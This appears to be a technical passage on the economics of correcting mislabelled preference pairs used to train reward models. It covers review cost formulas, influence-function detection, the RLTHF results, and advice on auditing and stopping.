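Crowdworkers and simulated raters clearly share some mistakes. Dubois and colleagues found that both preferred longer answers, so comparing their labels would not reveal this bias. Answers from their starting model averaged 278 characters, and the average rose to 570 when a reward model picked the best of 16 answers.

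People's and models' mistakes can also become more alike during labelling. In Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a spokeswoman says Mercor has caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI. The developer then pays for human judgement but receives another model's. Skywork's annotators may have been influenced too, since a model had already judged many of the answers they read, and Jain and colleagues found that raters tend to accept a model's judgement. A developer can reduce this risk by having people judge part of the gold set without seeing any model's judgements, and using that part to test the model judge.

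The gold set also becomes outdated as models change. A judge that is accurate on last year's answers may be worse on this year's, which are longer and have less obvious mistakes. Skywork's team could add 5,000 gold labels on current answers in about two weeks, for about $2,500 at the appendix's price. That is far more practical than relabelling millions of old pairs, though difficult answers would cost more to label if they needed experts.

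## Which corrections are worth their cost

People can recheck only a small share of a large dataset, so the developer has to choose which pairs they see. A review is worth paying for when

V × [p × f − (1 − p) × h] > C.

Here p is the chance that the existing label is wrong, f is the chance that the reviewer fixes a wrong label, and h is the chance that the reviewer spoils a correct one. V is the dollar value of the improvement to the trained model from correcting one label, and C is the cost of the review.

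The expression in brackets is the average number of errors a review removes, less the errors it creates. If the reviewer is right with probability a whatever the old label was, then f = a and h = 1 − a, and the expression reduces to

p − (1 − a).

A review helps only if the old label is more likely to be wrong than the reviewer is. If 4% of the labels in a batch are wrong, a reviewer with 95% accuracy who relabels the whole batch will leave 5% wrong.

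### Estimating the chance of an error and of a repair

The reward gap and the number of dissenting models in a committee can each rank pairs from most to least suspect, but neither gives the probability p that a label is wrong. To estimate p, the developer needs an *audit sample* of pairs drawn at random from each part of the ranking. Careful experts judge these pairs without seeing the old labels, and the share of labels they find wrong in each part is the estimate of p for that part. With 200 pairs from a part, the margin of error is about seven percentage points.

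Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, did something similar with HH-RLHF. People judged the 100 pairs that a detector had ranked as most suspect, and 100 random pairs:

| Pairs | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Flipping all 100 suspect labels would have fixed 47 and spoiled 38, a difference that could be due to chance. Human review would work much better. At $2 a pair and 95% reviewer accuracy, leaving ties aside, it would cost about $4.70 per net error removed among the suspect pairs and about $22 among the random ones.

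The developer can also use audited pairs as golden questions to measure the reviewers' accuracy. These pairs should come from the suspect part of the ranking, which may be harder than average for reviewers. Similarly, Jain and colleagues' raters did worse on the sentences the AI checker was least sure about.

Accuracy also depends on pay. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models raters whose accuracy depends on effort and who may rely on AI help instead of making that effort. In the model, the developer pays raters a bonus for each test question they answer correctly, and also pays to create the questions. A developer therefore can't assume that reviews will stay as accurate at half the price.

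### Estimating the effect on the trained model

Flipping a label changes the pair's push on the score gap by the same amount whatever the current scores are, because the pushes from the two possible labels always differ by σ(s) + σ(−s) = 1. But the push on one pair can affect the model's answers to other prompts a lot or hardly at all. *Influence functions* estimate this effect without retraining the model. For training pair i,

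influence = −g(validation)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(i),

where g(i) is the gradient of the pair's loss with respect to the model's parameters, g(validation) is the same for a small validation set, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the pair slightly more weight would increase the model's errors on the validation set.

H is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model. Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Processing 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours.

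They tested the method on 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs after flipping 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers. Their figures imply that catching 80% of these planted errors would mean flagging about 37% of the dataset, and that only one flagged label in seven would be a planted error. That is about twice the rate in a random sample. The best of the conventional scores they tried would have to flag about 65% of the dataset. (Some of the other flagged labels were probably real mistakes by the original raters, which this count leaves out.)

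The results depend heavily on the validation set. Fifty pairs were enough to detect the length bias, but only if the better answer in each pair was short. With a validation set of good long answers, the detector did much worse than guessing. A validation set from HelpSteer2 also worked poorly, because its pairs were too different from the training data.

If a validation set contains only one kind of pair, correcting labels with it can also make the reward model worse on the other kind. When Min and colleagues flipped the most suspect 9.8% of labels, the reward model's accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% on pairs with a short correct answer but fell from 44.9% to 38.1% on pairs with a long one. The gain is probably exaggerated because they used the same short-answer pairs to choose the flips. A developer that wants to reduce length bias without creating the opposite bias should include both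 kinds of pair in the validation set.

### Why near-ties are often poor buys

Methods for choosing what to label often pick the examples a model is least sure about. These are often the least worth correcting, because many are near-ties. Suppose careful people would choose the first answer in a pair 55% of the time. If the first answer therefore counts as the better one, the existing label has a 45% chance of being wrong. But a careful reviewer also has a 45% chance of choosing the other answer, so the expected gain in accuracy, p − (1 − a), is zero.

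A reviewer who is right 60% of the time would remove one net error in 20 reviews, at a cost of $40. The correction would be worth little, because an assistant that gives the slightly worse of two similar answers is almost as useful as one that gives the better answer.

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, used this reasoning to rank images for relabelling. Their priority score is

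−log q − H(q),

where q is the probability the model gives to the existing label. H(q) here is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is highest when the model can't decide. Subtracting it moves ambiguous images down the list.

For a preference pair with a single label, this score simplifies to −s × σ(−s), where s is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's. A near-tie has a priority near zero, and a label that the model contradicts by two points has a priority of 1.76. Among the labels that the model contradicts, priority always rises with the size of the gap, so sorting by reward gap, most negative first, gives the same order without the entropy term. This may explain why the term made less difference for Bernhardt and colleagues' chest X-rays, which had two possible labels, than for their everyday photographs, which had ten. They also suspected that the number of labels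 was the reason.

The method for ranking which images to relabel first was tested in a simulation that drew reviewers' answers from existing human labels. Each selected image received new labels until one label had a majority. With a standard model's ranking, reaching 90% correct labels took a third as many new labels as random selection on the X-ray dataset, and 40% as many on the photographs.

One of their results complicates the case against prioritising uncertain examples. They also tried a ranking that favours images on which slightly different versions of the model disagree. They corrected far fewer labels this way for the same budget, but the resulting classifier was about as accurate (68.3% compared with 68.4%, up from 64.1% before cleaning). Correcting some of the uncertain images apparently improved accuracy more per correction than fixing the clear mistakes did.

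New comparisons are also different, because Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos found in simulation that near-even pairs are the most informative. A second label on a near-tie adds information only if the developer keeps both labels instead of replacing the first. Near-ties can also be useful training data. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on only the third of pairs whose answers were high-quality and similarly scored worked at least as well as training on all of them. This supports keeping such pairs, but it doesn't justify paying someone to check which answer is slightly better.

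### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 100,000 pairs, 25% of them mislabeled. A detector flags 25,000 pairs, and an audit finds that 60% of the flagged labels are wrong. Expert reviewers cost $2 a pair and are right 95% of the time. The last column uses the (1 − 2ε)² rule to convert each dataset into an equivalent number of clean labels.

| Treatment of flagged pairs | Pairs left | Error rate | Worth in clean labels |
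|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 100,000 | 25% | 25,000 |
| Flip them all | 100,000 | 20% | 36,000 |
| Remove them all | 75,000 | 13.3% | 40,300 |
| Expert review | 100,000 | 11.25% | 60,100 |

Review costs $50,000 and removes 13,750 net errors, or $3.64 per error. Reviewing 25,000 random pairs would cost the same but remove only 5,000, at $10 each.

The developer could instead spend the $50,000 on new pairs from a crowd with the same 25% error rate. Each new pair is worth a quarter of a clean label, so the developer would need about 140,000 of them to match the gain from expert review. Review is therefore the better buy unless a new pair, including its prompt and answers, costs less than about 36 cents.

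This calculation assumes that errors are random, that most pairs are close, and that the new pairs are as useful as the old ones. It also assumes that the developer would otherwise keep the flagged pairs unchanged, and dropping this assumption can reverse the result. Removing flagged pairs costs almost nothing, and the developer can run the same detector on the new pairs. Suppose new pairs cost 50 cents each, so $50,000 buys 100,000. If the developer keeps the flagged pairs, the combined 200,000 pairs are worth 50,000 clean labels, less than the 60,100 from expert review. Removing the flagged pairs from both sets raises the total to about 80,700, which makes buying new pairs much better than expert review.

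The table shows the price below which new crowd pairs are the better buy, with one other assumption changed at a time:

| Assumptions about the review | Otherwise leave flagged pairs alone | Otherwise remove flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $0.36 | $1.02 |
| Reviewers are right 85% of the time | $0.45 | $1.65 |
| Only 40% of flagged labels are wrong | $0.61 | $0.73 |
| Review costs $9.25 | $1.65 | $4.73 |

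Five minutes of an average Mercor contractor's time costs $9.25. The cost per judged pair in *Skywork-Reward-V2* ranges from 10 to 70 cents, so it may fall below or above the 36-cent limit but is always below $1.02. If reviewers were right on fewer than about two thirds of the flagged pairs, paying them would leave the dataset less informative than removing the pairs for free.

Other assumptions favour review. Wrong labels on clear-cut pairs do more damage than the simple rule accounts for, so correcting them is worth more. Review also helps more when crowd raters make the same mistakes, because experts can correct them, but only in pairs the detector flags.

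### Rare but dangerous errors

The example treats all corrections as equally valuable, but correcting a label that favours a dangerous drug dose matters far more than correcting one that favours a dull joke. Suppose 10% of the labels on a set of medical safety pairs are wrong. If each review costs $2 and reviewers are 95% accurate, each net error removed costs $40. Reviewing these pairs is a better use of money than reviewing the flagged pairs in the example if a safety correction is worth more than 11 times as much as a correction to a flagged pair.

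The reviewer's accuracy also matters more when errors are rare. Raising it from 95% to 99% increases the net errors removed per review by 80% if 10% of the labels are wrong, but by only 7% if 60% are wrong. Specialists are therefore easiest to justify on high-stakes pairs whose labels are mostly right.

Influence scores based on average validation loss can miss these errors. If one validation pair in 200 concerns drug doses, such pairs contribute little to the average. The developer can calculate influence separately on a set of safety pairs, as Min and colleagues did with a set for concise answers. But how much extra weight to give the result depends on how much harm the developer thinks a bad answer would do, and preference data don't measure that harm.

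### What RLTHF achieved with 6% of the labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a way to combine model labels with a small number of well-chosen human ones. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback.) They tested it on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The method works on a random quarter of the dataset:

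1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model learns from these labels and ranks the pairs by reward gap.
3. The method flips the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly. People label the next most suspect pairs, amounting to 4% of the quarter in each round.
4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated four times, and from the model labels that look most reliable. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

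The final reward model labels the whole dataset. With human labels on 6% of HH-RLHF (about 9,700 pairs), the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels on 7% of TL;DR (about 6,500 pairs), it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%.

Xu and colleagues then used DPO to train a small assistant on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its answers with those of the same model before DPO:

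| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on all pairs, after flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Original human labels on all pairs | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF appears to do better than labelling everything by hand, but the experiment reused the datasets' existing labels as its "human" labels, after Xu and colleagues had altered many of them. They trained a reward model on the original labels, flipped every label that it contradicted (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR), and treated the result as the correct answers.

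Their reason was that both datasets contain many mistakes, and the flipped labels did produce better assistants. But labels that a reward model has edited are unusually easy for another reward model to learn. Many of the flipped pairs were probably also near-ties. In the experiment, the simulated reviewer always gave the "correct" answer on such pairs, but real reviewers often wouldn't. The 6% and 7% are therefore probably too low for real human feedback.

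The comparison with random selection is fairer because both methods used the same altered labels. RLTHF's win rate was 5.6 points higher on HH-RLHF and 2.5 points higher on TL;DR, and each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. This supports choosing suspect pairs for review, at least when reviewers are reliable.

A further test shows that the value of a correction also depends on how training uses it. Five rounds of RLTHF raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%, starting from labels by GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model. When training neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful model labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%, compared with 75.7% with no human labels. The few corrections had almost no effect when they were mixed with many uncorrected errors.

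Xu and colleagues also argue against paying people to label pairs that the model labels with just over 50% accuracy. Under the decision rule, whether these pairs are worth reviewing depends on why the accuracy is so low. If a reviewer is right on 95% of them, each review removes about 0.45 errors on average, not much less than in the worked example. If the pairs are near-ties, each review removes almost no errors.

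### Deciding which labels people should supply

A developer can decide in advance whether a person or a model should label each item, rather than reviewing bad labels later. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system that does this for online shopping data. For each item, it estimates whether a model's immediate answer will be good enough, whether the model should reason first, or whether both approaches are likely to fail. People review the items in the last group. The system treats their verdicts as correct, though the paper acknowledges that people can disagree, especially about subjective rules.

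Expert review can be less worthwhile when a cheaper option exists. In the worked example, suppose a strong model could judge the flagged pairs for 5 cents each with 80% accuracy, removing 10,000 net errors for $1,250. Using experts instead would remove another 3,750 errors but cost $48,750 more, or $13 per additional error. It would probably be better to send experts only the pairs on which the strong model has low confidence. This assumes that the strong model doesn't make the same mistakes as the detector, which the developer would have to check in the audit.

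*ACT as Human* (2025) suggests how large the budget for human review should be. A model labels the data, a critic flags labels that look wrong, and people review them. If the critic were perfect and the model mislabelled 15% of the data, people would need to review only 15%. In tests on six datasets, a budget equal to the model's error rate was always slightly too small, because the critic missed some errors. Adding a 10% buffer nearly closed the gap in the trained models' accuracy on four datasets and reduced it on the other two.

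Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study how to divide a budget between expensive correct answers and cheap judgements of which of two model outputs is closer to correct. Their aim is to estimate a statistical quantity, such as how hedging relates to politeness. Their method uses a small labelled set to choose the probability of buying each kind of label for each item, so that the estimate is as precise as possible. They prove that some correct answers are always needed for the estimate to settle on the right value. The cheap judgements are worth buying only if they add enough information for their price. Because the method is designed for estimation, the exact split wouldn't carry over to training an assistant.

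Developers can also keep budgeting during training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the developer buys correct answers for only some of the prompts in each round of reinforcement learning and combines the model's responses to make labels for the rest.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing which human comparisons to buy when ranking language models for a leaderboard. A model judge can supply the other verdicts, and human labels correct for its bias. The method requires every comparison to have some chance of going to a person. Cleaning has the same requirement, because a developer that reviews only flagged pairs can't tell how many errors remain among the others.

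### When to stop

Before buying another batch of reviews, the developer can have experts judge a random sample of the pairs in it. The batch is worth reviewing only if

p > C/V + (1 − a).

For example, if a correction is worth $5, a review costs $2 and reviewers are 95% accurate, the developer should stop reviewing when fewer than 45% of the labels in the next batch are wrong. If the developer estimates that share from a sample of 200 labels, a result within about seven percentage points of 45% is too close to show whether to stop.

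By the (1 − 2ε)² rule, each correction is worth 4(1 − 2ε) clean labels, which is 2.0 at an error rate of 25% and 3.1 at 11.25%. Corrections become more valuable as the error rate falls, but wrong labels also become harder to find. Eventually reviewers spend most of their time confirming correct labels, and they occasionally change a correct label to a wrong one.

The developer also needs a random audit of the whole dataset, including pairs that the detector never flagged. The auditors have to be more accurate than the reviewers. After the expert review in the worked example, 11.25% of labels are wrong, but auditors who mislabel 5% of pairs would report an error rate of about 15%. They would report 5% even if the dataset had no errors left.

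Developers should clean test data before training data, as Bernhardt and colleagues recommend. Until the test labels are acceptably accurate, a developer can't tell whether cleaning the training data helped. In one of the team's experiments, 40% of the test labels were wrong, and the worse of two classifiers scored slightly higher on them, at 46.5% against 45.9%. Its true accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 69.9% for the other. After the team relabelled the most suspect 20% of the test set, the better classifier scored higher.

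Auditors should count the wrong labels and record why each one is wrong. If the same error keeps recurring in newly collected pairs, the developer should spend money on improving the rater protocol instead of correcting labels. Auditors can check for recurring errors by sending pairs whose labels experts have corrected to new raters working under the old protocol. If raters normally make independent mistakes on 25% of pairs, the new raters should mislabel about 25 of 100 such pairs. If they mislabel 70, most of the original errors were not random, and relabelling under that protocol will keep reproducing them.

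A recurring error also keeps costing money for as long as the developer collects data. Suppose raters judge 10,000 pairs a week and wrongly prefer an answer with an invented link in 500 of them. Removing those errors at $3.64 each costs $1,820 a week. A $20,000 link checker in the rating interface that prevented 80% of them would pay for itself in 14 weeks. It would probably do so sooner, because a detector trained on the raters' labels is likely to miss a mistake that most of them make.

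Expert labels can also help the developer find out what raters are getting wrong. Min and colleagues simulated a rater who gave the wrong weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They used influence functions to find which of the rater's labels conflicted most with an expert's judgements on other pairs, and adjusted the rater's weights to match. The rater's agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%, and the method worked with about 50 expert labels. A developer can't adjust a real person's judgement so directly, but could use the conflicting pairs as training examples for raters and rewrite the instructions that led to them.
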